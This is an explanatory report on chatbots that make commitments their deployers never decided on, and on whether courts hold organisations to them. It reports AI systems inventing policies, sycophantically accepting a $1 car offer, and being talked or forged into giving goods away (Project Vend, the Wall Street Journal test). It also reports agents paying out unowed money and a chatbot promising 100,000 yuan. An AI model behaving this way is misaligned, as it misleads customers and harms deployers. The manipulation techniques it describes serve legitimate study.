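# When a Chatbot's Statements Are Used Against the Organisation That Deployed It

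## How a chatbot's words are used against the organisation behind it

Many shops, airlines and other businesses now use chatbots, AI systems that converse with users, to answer questions that staff used to answer. The deployer is the organisation that offers the chatbot to users under its own name, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies it. Chatbots sometimes make invented statements, meaning ones the deployer never decided on, such as a discount code that nobody created, a refund policy that does not exist or a promise to pay. Users then take these statements to staff, a court, a regulator or a newspaper and demand that the deployer honour them.

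A seller's AI customer service told a car buyer that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees. When the buyer came to complete the purchase, sales staff asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. The case is one of the model complaints that the China Consumers Association published in 2026, and it opens 人民网's *人民直击｜AI客服的承诺，算数吗？* (2026), a report on the People's Daily website whose title means roughly "Do an AI customer service agent's promises count?"

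### From the conversation to the settlement

A hypothetical British shop sells a sofa for £1,200. A customer chats with the shop's chatbot about discounts, and it produces a code for 40% off. Nobody at the shop created the code, and the checkout rejects it. The customer still demands the sofa for £720, so £480 is in dispute. A dispute like this goes through five steps.

1. The chatbot makes a statement. For the sofa it is a commitment, a statement that the deployer will do something, in this case sell at a lower price. In other disputes it is a false account of a policy, or an AI admission: text in which an AI system says that it, or the organisation behind it, was at fault.
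2. The user keeps a copy, usually a screenshot or a saved transcript (the words that user and chatbot exchanged). The shop may hold a fuller record, the log, which adds times, software versions, instructions and any documents the system looked up. It may also have kept nothing.
3. The user shows the copy to someone with power over the deployer. A shop assistant may be able to override a price, and a judge or regulator can order payment. A journalist can only embarrass the shop, which is sometimes enough.
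4. That person decides whose statement it is and what it proves. Whose it is depends on attribution, the legal step of treating the chatbot's words as the deployer's own. What it proves depends on whether the chatbot produced those words at all, and in reply to what.
5. The deployer pays, refuses or settles. The shop can sell at £720, hold out for £1,200, or offer something in between.

The person who has to decide arrives late and sees little, perhaps only a phone held across a counter. By then it is too late to create the useful evidence if it doesn't already exist. The shop can't settle the matter by asking the chatbot the customer's question again, because these systems produce text in a way that can give different answers to the same question.

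### How a language model comes to invent a policy

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

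This procedure never compares the finished sentence with what a shop has decided. The sentence may still be true, since models get a great deal right. Kalai and colleagues explain which facts models get wrong by relating writing to an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, then uses the model's probabilities to tell them apart. They proved that the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in this sorting, minus two corrections, which are small when the possible false answers far outnumber the true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can sort correct spellings from incorrect ones and seldom misspells words. But birthdays follow no pattern, and if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, the result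 predicts that a model fresh from its first round of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A single shop's refund window or discount code looks much more like a birthday than like spelling, because it is arbitrary and may appear in few or no public texts. It can also change from one month to the next. The model has learned from the codes and policies of many other shops, so it can produce one in the right form even when it doesn't know the real one.

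A chatbot could avoid inventing answers by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say it often doesn't because of the way developers grade models: most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this account alongside a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of invention on every possible input. It also cites research that traces part of the problem to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them, and evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Deployers can therefore expect better models to invent statements less often, but would be unwise to assume they will stop entirely.

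Customers seldom use the model on its own. The deployer or vendor first writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. The sofa shop's system prompt might limit the chatbot to questions about furniture and forbid it to offer discounts. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the deployer's files, such as the returns policy or the current price list, and adds them to the model's input. After the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had trouble with its AI agent, the University of Sydney (2026) explained that a model does not automatically have today's prices without this kind of connection to a live database, and a weak connection can leave it giving old ones.

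Instructions and documents make a correct answer more likely but do not guarantee it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models relied on whether a claim had appeared in their training text rather than on the passage they were given. A chatbot may therefore have the right returns policy in its input and still give the one that most shops have. The input also includes the customer's messages alongside the shop's instructions, so a customer can use a leading question, persistence or bargaining to get the chatbot to make a particular statement, which is known as elicitation. The customer normally sees neither the system prompt nor the retrieved passages, so a transcript leaves out much of what produced the answer.

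### Talking and acting

Some chatbots only produce text, while others have tools that let the model's output trigger actions in another system. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says such AI agents can break a goal into subtasks, retrieve live data and carry out actions such as payments on their own.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It managed stock, prices and customer messages, and could change prices at the checkout. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, an error that could do harm only if someone acted on it. Customers, who were Anthropic employees, also talked it into numerous discount codes and lower prices, and it gave away goods from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. These discounts and gifts directly lost the shop money.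 The model is now old, and newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the experiment's second phase, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* still lists human manipulation among the significant obstacles.

Deployers can separate the chatbot that talks to customers from the tools that take actions such as issuing discounts. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), a human adviser types a prompt and AI generates a discount code in about a minute, a job that used to take ten minutes and about 15 screens. The agent that shoppers use on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites verifies them and looks up their orders, using only preapproved language, and gives them no direct access to the code generator.

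The sofa shop's chatbot can only produce text, so the discount code it gave does not work at the checkout, and the shop still has the £480. If the chatbot could create working codes, the checkout would have charged £720, and the shop would be the one asking to reverse the discount.

Customers cannot see which sort of chatbot they are dealing with, and they can reasonably think that a shop's chatbot can cut a price. Fortune (2024) reported on Nibble, a chatbot built to haggle with online shoppers, who compared on social media how low they had got it to go. Hinojosa argues in a legal essay, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, that consumers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one when they rely on it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) observes that an invented policy delivered through a company's own support channel looks real to the customer and later to the court.

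### Who is holding the screenshot

Four quite different people could walk into the shop with the same picture of a 40% code.

The first possibility is that the customer was honestly misled. They asked whether there were any discounts, got the code and believed it. The Chinese car buyer was also misled, as was the passenger who won a claim against Air Canada after its chatbot misdescribed its bereavement fares. Such a customer may have spent money or passed up another offer because of what the chatbot said.

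An opportunist draws the statement out on purpose and then tries to hold the organisation to it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts the Air Canada case with one in which a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering a new car for $1, an offer that did not bind the dealer. Hinojosa describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour talking a small British shop's chatbot up to an 80% discount. Some people do it for fun. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic recounted that mischievous employees goaded its AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Opportunists and honest customers can be hard to tell apart because bargaining is ordinary and some shops invite it, so an hour of haggling does not prove bad faith. It matters more whether the customer believed, at the end, that the shop had agreed to the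 price, and a screenshot of the last message is almost no evidence of that.

Testers are officials or campaigners who question a chatbot to collect its answers as evidence, not to buy anything. In Britain, the official might come from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer regulator. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business must respond accurately to queries about prices, products and rights, and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law. It makes little difference to a tester that the shop would have refused the chatbot's discount code at the till. The shop will want to know how hard the tester pushed the chatbot to get its answer.

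A customer can also forge the evidence, by typing a discount code the chatbot never produced into a screenshot or by cutting out the line in which the chatbot said that no discount was available. Retailers already face this kind of fraud with other evidence. The fraud-prevention firm Forter found that damage claims made with AI are the fastest-growing form of return abuse, and Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) describes doctored receipts and invented pictures of torn clothing. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), records similar fakes at Amazon and the French retailer Fnac. Both reports concern pictures of goods and purchase documents, and neither shows how common forged chats are. But a chat window is mostly plain text, which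 a customer can change with a web browser's built-in editing tools before taking a screenshot.

### What each side needs

Customers need someone to answer for what they are told. Philosophers have worried that AI systems could open a "responsibility gap", in which neither the developer nor the user could control what the system did, and the system itself cannot bear blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply with an analogy from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, and supervises while the child carries the gun and does most of the work, the adult bears most or all of the responsibility. Similarly, an AI system often acts together with the people who design and supervise it, and those people can answer for what it does.

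The analogy suits the honest sofa customer well, who supervised nothing. It suits the opportunist less well, because someone who spends an hour steering a chatbot towards a price has taken over part of the adult's role. Hinojosa would place the risk on businesses because they choose to deploy chatbots, set their procedures and can monitor them, while customers can check very little. That argument is also strongest for people who took the chatbot at its word, and Hinojosa concedes that the customer's conduct made the 80% case easier to resolve.

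Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds a business responsible for what an AI agent does just as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent, so a shop cannot send its customer to the vendor. Customers also need to reach a person who can deal with the complaint. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 businesses in California must try to connect chatbot users with a human within 15 minutes or call them back.

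Deployers need a way to tell these claimants apart so that they can treat the people their chatbot misled fairly without paying forgers. A shop might well give up £480 on a single sofa to keep a customer. If that customer posts the screenshot online and a hundred others arrive with copies of it, making the same concession to them would cost £48,000, and some of them may never have spoken to the chatbot.

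## How chatbots come to say what the organisation never decided

A chatbot can invent a policy in answer to an ordinary question, misread information it already has, agree with something the customer suggests, or give in after long persuasion. The cause affects both how much of the blame falls on the customer and what the deployer has to fix. For example, instructing the chatbot to refuse haggling won't fill a gap in the returns policy.

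### Inventing an answer to an ordinary question

In April 2025 programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding tool from the company Anysphere, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One emailed support, and "Sam" replied that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. No such rule existed, and Sam was a chatbot. The customer did not suspect this, according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), and other users who saw the story on Reddit took it as official confirmation of a new policy. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations.

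Anysphere apologised, told users on Reddit that they were free to use Cursor on several machines, and blamed a "hallucination", meaning plausible but false output from a model. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reported that, according to a company representative, the team was also checking whether recent security updates had caused the logouts. The chatbot may therefore have presented a software fault to customers as a rule.

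The chatbot very likely had no document explaining the logouts, because the company was still looking for the cause. A device limit was a plausible explanation. Many subscription services have one, so the idea would have appeared often in the model's training text. "I don't know" was the better answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual grading of models discourages it.

Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, created this kind of gap on purpose. They had AI coding agents build customer-support agents from the internal documents of fictional companies, then tested those support agents on simulated customers. In one version of the documents, they deleted the clause naming the team that handles audit-log exports. The support agent should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a human. Support agents from six of the seven builders failed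 all of these tickets. These agents sent the request to a team that appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and told the customer it had gone there. Deleting decisive clauses from two rules lowered the share of tickets resolved by a median of 15 percentage points, far more than scattering the rules over several pages did.

### Misreading information that is there

A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the right information is in the model's input. Unless the deployer builds a separate step to copy a figure from the customer's record into the reply, the model generates the figure like any other word. The input may contain several balances, dates or versions of a rule that would fit the sentence, so the model can produce the wrong one. A misread loan balance led to a dispute at the car dealer BMW Toronto.

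In most of the failures that Devanathan and colleagues recorded, the agent already had the rule it needed. Their fictional airline started with more than 10,000 documents and chats, including many old drafts and superseded policies. Even when agents had every rule a ticket required, they failed four tickets in ten. Once six or more outdated versions of the rules had accumulated alongside the current ones, the share of tickets resolved fell from about seven in ten to about one in three.

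When a chatbot retrieves short passages cut from longer documents, it can miss the heading that marks a page as a draft or the exception in the next paragraph. Agents that worked from such passages of the airline's raw documents scored 13 percentage points below the best designs. Pass rates rose by roughly 9 to 10 points when agents could open and search the files directly, which let them check a page's headings and status before relying on it.

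Agents also misread customers, often by acting too early. Some simulated customers got a detail wrong and corrected it in their next message. Their tickets passed less than half as often as those from plainly cooperative customers, which passed 66% of the time. The agent had often changed the ticket or paid out money before the correction came, and it failed to reverse what it had done.

### Agreeing with what the customer suggests

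A leading question contains the answer the customer hopes for, as in "The fee is included in the price, isn't it?" A language model tends to agree partly because it continues text, and in ordinary writing a reply usually accepts the premise of the question. Later training on human ratings strengthens this tendency because raters reward agreement, and researchers call the result sycophancy.

In the best-known commercial example, from December 2023, a user of the chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, offered $1 for a 2024 Tahoe. The chatbot accepted and called the offer legally binding. The car's real price was $76,000 or $81,000, according to headlines collected by the AI Incident Database. Futurism reported that the dealer did not honour the offer and that Fullpath, which supplied chatbots to hundreds of dealerships, shut the chatbot down on that dealer's website.

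The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the story broke, and they refused questions unrelated to cars. Its journalists therefore could not prove that the chatbots had earlier given people largely unrestricted access to ChatGPT, and they treated the screenshots as evidence only on the assumption that the screenshots were authentic.

Horwitz defended the product, telling reporters that Fullpath's logs showed people trying for hours. Gizmodo Australia repeats the claim that the chatbot resisted many attempts and never disclosed confidential dealership data. That may well be true, but it gives a dealer little reassurance, because someone who can keep trying for free needs to succeed only once. If a chatbot resists 99% of independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed.

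Models still give up correct answers too easily. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by giving them the same tasks with different simulated users. In one financial question, the client objected to the recommended way of hedging a risk but offered no new facts. The models withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had initially matched the experts' preferred one. GPT-6 Astra's score against the expert marking scheme fell from 64.8 to 53.4, yet it got full marks for meeting the client's expressed needs. A deployer that measured only how well its chatbot responded to customers would have missed the drop.

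Deng and colleagues chose that question as an illustration, and they warn that some alternatives to the experts' answer were valid. But the pattern also appeared across their financial tasks, where the loss of previously earned marks was 9 percentage points larger with sceptical and contrarian users than with other users.

### Giving way under persuasion

In Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, the system prompt told the model that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Customers bargained with it for about a month over Slack, a workplace chat program. The model issued discount codes, then let many other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model agreed as readily as it had with customers seeking discounts. It called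 the objection an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic speculated that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. A long conversation makes this worse, because the system prompt stays the same length while the customer's messages and the model's own concessions accumulate in the input. After a hundred messages, most of the input may be an argument for a lower price.

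Journalists at the Wall Street Journal ran a harsher test in November 2025, according to an account republished by To Vima. The AI shopkeeper kept to its rules when only a few colleagues were in the chat, but then the paper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages talking it into a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. The British shop's 80% discount had taken only an hour to obtain. Another journalist cited a fake company rule, and the model cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals more easily because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, had filled up.

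For the second phase Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting, which made its prices higher and its promised waits longer, but both more realistic. A second AI agent became its manager. Discounts then fell by about 80%, partly because customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, and giveaways fell by half. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thought the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

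Some commitments took no persuasion. An engineer asked whether the shop would fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Both AI agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a $260 deal, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

For a while, the newer version at the newspaper refused price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist who had sent the 140 messages returned with a forged company document and fake minutes of a meeting in which the board had supposedly suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that the shop's model had fewer safeguards than the models ordinary Claude users get.

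Newer models run a simulated shop far better than older ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model manages a vending business for a simulated year, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance, at $15,514.70 over five runs, compared with $11,181.87 for Claude Opus 5. The balance measures how well a model trades, and only indirectly how well it resists customers who ask for free goods.

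### How often agents keep to company policy

The first widely used test of customer-service agents, τ-bench, came out in 2024. Simulated customers asked to rebook a flight or get a refund, and the agent had to handle the request within the company's rules. Its early scores were unreliable because the test itself had faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The researcher Barres dates later versions to June 2025 and March 2026, and the March version included fixes to tasks.

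*τ-knowledge*, a paper from Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind the τ-bench family of tests, reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older airline, retail and telecom tests. The paper introduced a harder test, set in a bank with 698 documents. A typical task needs information from about 19 of them and nine or ten actions in the bank's systems, in the right order. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt. Even when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents, the best result at launch was only about 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the policies rather than finding them. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since measured 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind.

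PersonaChatBench includes 132 customer-service cases, scored mainly on the outcome of the case and the agent's actions. Gemini 3.8 scored 94.15 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 82.71 and MiniMax M3 22.66, so a deployer's choice of model makes a large difference. Results also varied with the customer's manner. Astra succeeded in 94.70% of conversations with customers who doubted themselves and 71.97% of those with customers who asked for reasons, partly because requests for reasons can lead agents to escalate cases to a manager unnecessarily.

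Context2Agent Bench measures customer pressure most directly. One simulated customer hid a fake system command for a $500 travel credit in the conversation. No agent paid, not even in the 27 runs where the builder had left out the airline's rule against such commands. Other customers politely asked for an exception to a cancellation deadline or for help with a relative's booking they had no authority over. Roughly nine in ten agents paid out money the customer was not owed, even when they had the rule forbidding it. The agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and each configuration ran once, so this result covers only one model on a few kinds of ticket. The contrast makes sense because developers train models to refuse things that look like attacks, and a polite request for an exception looks like ordinary customer service.

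An agent can pass these tests and still say something false. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, Gemini 3.8 correctly restored a customer's service and closed the case as the policy required, but added an unsupported explanation. Devanathan and colleagues also score the final state of the ticketing system and ignore the wording. *Beyond IVR* (2026) similarly criticises tests that check only whether the customer's goal was met, because an agent can go straight to approval and skip the checks that the company requires. Its own test, JourneyBench, scores whether the agent followed the required sequence of actions.

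### From a small rate to a monthly count

None of these scores measures how often chatbots make unauthorised commitments in ordinary use, where most customers ask simple questions. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a chatbot makes one unauthorised commitment in every 10,000 conversations and has 50,000 conversations a month.

- The expected number is 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 a month.
- If conversations are independent, the chance of a month without any is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%.
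- The chance of at least one is therefore about 99.3%.

A small shop with 2,000 conversations a month would expect one every five months and have a 91% chance of at least one in a year. The larger deployer's rate would have to fall to about one in a million to bring its monthly chance below 5%.

Rates this low are also hard to test. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, a deployer would need about 30,000 test conversations with no unauthorised commitments. Context2Agent Bench had 15,571 conversations in total.

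Real errors are not independent, either. Sierra ran each banking task four times, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four. If it had the same independent chance of passing every attempt at every task, it would have passed all four attempts on only about 2% of tasks. It must have passed some tasks consistently and failed others consistently. Similarly, a gap in a deployer's documents will cause the chatbot to mislead many of the customers who ask about it. Errors can still average five a month over the long run, but the deployer might see none for several months and then dozens in a week.

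### What lowers the rate

Deployers can buy a better model or improve how they deploy it, and the evidence on which matters more is mixed. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested agents under a manager who grew increasingly dissatisfied with their numbers but never permitted them to break a rule. Its subtitle attributes compliance to deployment practice, not model capability. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents traded books on behalf of employees. When Anthropic re-ran the market with other models and other instructions, the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. The two findings are compatible if written instructions are a weak part of deployment practice. The agents that paid out under polite pressure often had the right instruction and broke it.

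The simplest measure is to narrow the chatbot's task. A chatbot that answers only questions about deliveries has fewer chances to invent a refund policy. But Fullpath's restriction to car topics would not by itself have blocked the $1 sale, because car topics include prices. To stop price promises, a deployer has to exclude prices as a topic, and some customers will then go elsewhere.

Good retrieval reduces both invention and misreading, especially when someone keeps the documents current. In the airline test, agents that worked from raw documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on rules that had changed than on new ones. The difference was 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders had rewritten the documents into compact notes and replaced old rules at each update. But rewriting documents cannot supply a policy that nobody has written, and the audit-log tickets show how an agent may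 then supply its own.

An output check compares the draft answer with the deployer's records before the customer sees it. The sofa shop could block any discount code missing from its database and any price that differs from its price list. Ordinary software can do this reliably because it can match codes and prices exactly against the records. A sentence like the one from Cursor's chatbot is harder to check, because the company had no record that "there is no device limit". A second model could judge such sentences, but Project Vend's manager shows the risk of using the same model to check itself.

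Checks also work on actions. Most of the few agents that refused undeserved payouts had to go through a checklist of conditions before paying, though a checklist covers only the conditions its builder thought of. Devanathan and colleagues recommend asking the customer to confirm before any action that changes an account, which would also catch cases where customers correct themselves.

An organisation can prevent the direct loss by not letting its chatbot set prices or issue codes, but the chatbot can still promise a price in words, as the sofa shop's did. The Chevrolet dealer kept its car, but Fullpath had to take the chatbot offline, and the user had a screenshot of the deal.

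## When a chatbot's promise binds the organisation

The sofa customer has a picture of a 40% code, but to get the sofa for £720 they must show that the chatbot's words are part of a contract. In English law, and the many legal systems that grew out of it, a contract requires an offer by one side, an acceptance by the other, an apparent intention on both sides to make a legal bargain, and something that each side gives or promises in return. A chatbot's promise of 40% off is at most an offer until the customer accepts it, and the shop can normally withdraw it before then.

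A price on a shelf or a web page is usually an invitation to treat, which means the shop is inviting customers to make offers rather than making one itself. The customer makes an offer by placing an order, and the shop can refuse it. Many online shops delay acceptance further by saying in their terms that no contract exists until they dispatch the goods. But a chatbot talks to one person about one purchase. "Order today and this sofa is yours for £720" looks much more like an offer than a price tag does, and a customer who replies "I'll take it" has arguably accepted.

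Courts settle such arguments by asking how a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood the words. The other side's private intentions do not count, because otherwise anyone who regretted a bargain could escape it by claiming not to have meant it. This test suits chatbots because nobody has to work out what a language model intended. It also limits what customers can claim, because the reasonable person is assumed to know what the actual customer knew. The user who proposed the one-dollar car deal could hardly have thought the dealer was selling at that price.

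### Whose words they are

An offer binds the shop only if it is the shop's offer. With human staff, the law of agency usually decides whether it is. Suppose a manager has forbidden discounts, but a sales assistant agrees to 10% off. The assistant had no actual authority. But the shop put the assistant on the sales floor to deal with customers, who could reasonably assume that sales staff can agree a small discount, so apparent authority binds the shop. That authority has to come from the shop's own conduct, and the assistant can't create it just by claiming to have it. A customer can't rely on it if they knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the assistant was not allowed to give the discount.

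Hinojosa thinks chatbots fit this doctrine as it stands. The shop gives the chatbot its branding and an official customer-service role, and customers respond to the chatbot's assurances. Traditional agency law requires an agent to be a person, but Hinojosa argues that courts can apply apparent authority without recognising the AI as one. Legislators have mostly taken the simpler approach of treating the software as a tool, so that its words count as those of the organisation using it.

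In the United States the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. The drafters explained that such a program is a tool with no will of its own, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

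Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the drafters take to include the acts of the person's electronic agent. Section 14 allows a program and an individual to form a contract. Massachusetts has enacted nearly the same wording in its own *Section 14*. A company therefore can't escape a contract by arguing that no employee intended it, because the drafters located the necessary intention in the programming and use of the machine. In 1999 they had in mind software that stays within preset instructions, but they also foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts room to read the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

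Attribution establishes only whose words they are. Their effect depends on context and on ordinary contract law, which the Act does not change. Under the Act, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated system can undo the order if the system gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have gained nothing from them. The company has no matching right when its own program goes wrong. It must rely on the general law of mistake unless the two sides had agreed a security procedure that would have caught the error.

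The newer Model Law on Automated Contracting deals directly with unexpected output. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published it with a guide for countries that want to enact it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough to defeat attribution. To identify the user, UNCITRAL suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Those factors point mainly to the sofa shop, even if a vendor runs the software. The shop may have its own claim against the vendor, which the Model Law does not affect.

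Article 8 is optional, and it limits the risk that article 7 puts on the user. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two things are true:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

A deployer might struggle to meet the first condition, because anyone running a chatbot in 2026 can expect it to invent something eventually. But under UNCITRAL's guide, the condition applies to the particular action in its circumstances, and a shop that knows its chatbot makes errors may still have no reason to expect it to offer an 80% discount on a large order. The second condition protects honest customers, who can rely on the chatbot's output, however unexpected it was to the shop, unless they knew or should have known that something was wrong.

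Parties can also agree to share these risks differently. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for businesses, and it builds on the Model Law. The European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used a general-purpose chatbot to look up universities for a sibling's application, and it gave him false information about a campus. *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* (Sixth Tone) reports that the campus did not exist, while *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the chatbot got the location of a main campus wrong. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right. It then wrote, in Li's translation, "If the generated content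 is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan", and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

Liang did sue there, for 9,999 yuan, about a tenth of what the chatbot had promised. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the promise bound the company. The court rejected both arguments in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court had not published the full judgment by February 2026, when CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) based its account of the reasoning on the court's announcement.

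The promise failed for three reasons:

- An AI system is not a legal person in Chinese law, so it cannot make a binding declaration of its own.
- The declaration was not the company's either. The chatbot was not its agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the company had used it as a "programmatic tool" to convey a decision to pay compensation.
- Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because people generally understand that such systems produce uncertain answers.

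The court required Liang to show fault in his claim over the false information. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, but the court classed generative AI as a service, partly because it has no stable quality that anyone could inspect. The court also thought strict liability would burden providers and hold back innovation.

Liang could not hold the company liable for the error because it had done what the court considered reasonable. It had completed the required security filings, built several layers of safeguards, and put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface itself. Chinese rules require providers to take measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The court thought the technology could not check every answer on every subject. Sixth Tone adds that Liang had shown no actual harm, since the error had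 not affected his later decisions.

### Would a shop's own chatbot get the same result?

The point about legal personality applies to every chatbot, but it does little to decide whether a chatbot's promise binds the organisation. The American drafters and UNCITRAL also start from the premise that software has no will or legal personality, and they conclude that its output is attributed to whoever uses the software. The company in Hangzhou therefore also needed the second reason, which depends on what the chatbot is for.

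Liang's chatbot answered questions about anything, and the campus belonged to someone else. A shop's sales chatbot tells customers the shop's own prices and terms, so it looks much more like a tool for conveying the shop's decisions. The shop could reply that it never decided on a 40% discount, so there was no decision to convey. That argument might succeed on a narrow reading of the judgment, but it would mean that no invented statement would bind a deployer, including an assurance about transfer fees like the one given to the Chinese car buyer. It is hard to see why a court would want that result.

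The argument about reliance is weaker for a shop too. Someone who doubts what a general chatbot says about a university can check with the university, but the sofa customer is already asking the shop. A shop also has the technical means to check its chatbot's discount codes. The lawyer Ivy Liang of Gowling WLG, who shares the claimant's surname, reads the Chinese cases as holding companies to a higher standard when they have more control and gain more commercially. A retailer has a lot of control over its sales chatbot and a lot to gain commercially from it.

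The absence of harm would also matter less. A customer suing over careless misinformation generally has to show a loss, but a customer with a contract can claim the value of the bargain, which for the sofa is the £480 difference.

So a retailer should not expect the Hangzhou result to protect it when its own chatbot misquotes a price. It would have a better chance if the chatbot had promised something far outside its job. Sixth Tone reports that an AI system offered a Chinese security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and gave him a signing date. If a furniture shop's chatbot made that offer, the shop could argue quite convincingly that no customer should treat it as coming from the shop.

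### When the buyer knows the price is wrong

Sellers made expensive pricing errors online long before they had chatbots, and the leading case comes from Singapore. *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity* recounts how an employee of Digilandmall uploaded a training template to the live website, and a laser printer that cost S$3,854 went on sale for S$66. Before the company noticed, 784 people had ordered more than 4,000 of them. Six friends ordered 1,606 in the early hours of 13 January 2003, according to the trial judgment by Rajah (2004). They would have paid about S$106,000 for printers normally priced at nearly S$6.2 million.

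The seller's system had automatically sent confirmations within minutes. When the company refused to deliver, the friends sued to enforce the sale, saying they had not known of the mistake. But the case report, *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd*, records that they had searched the web for the printer's real price before ordering. They lost the case. According to *Unilateral Mistake in Contract* (2004), Rajah found that they knew, or had a real belief, that the price was an error.

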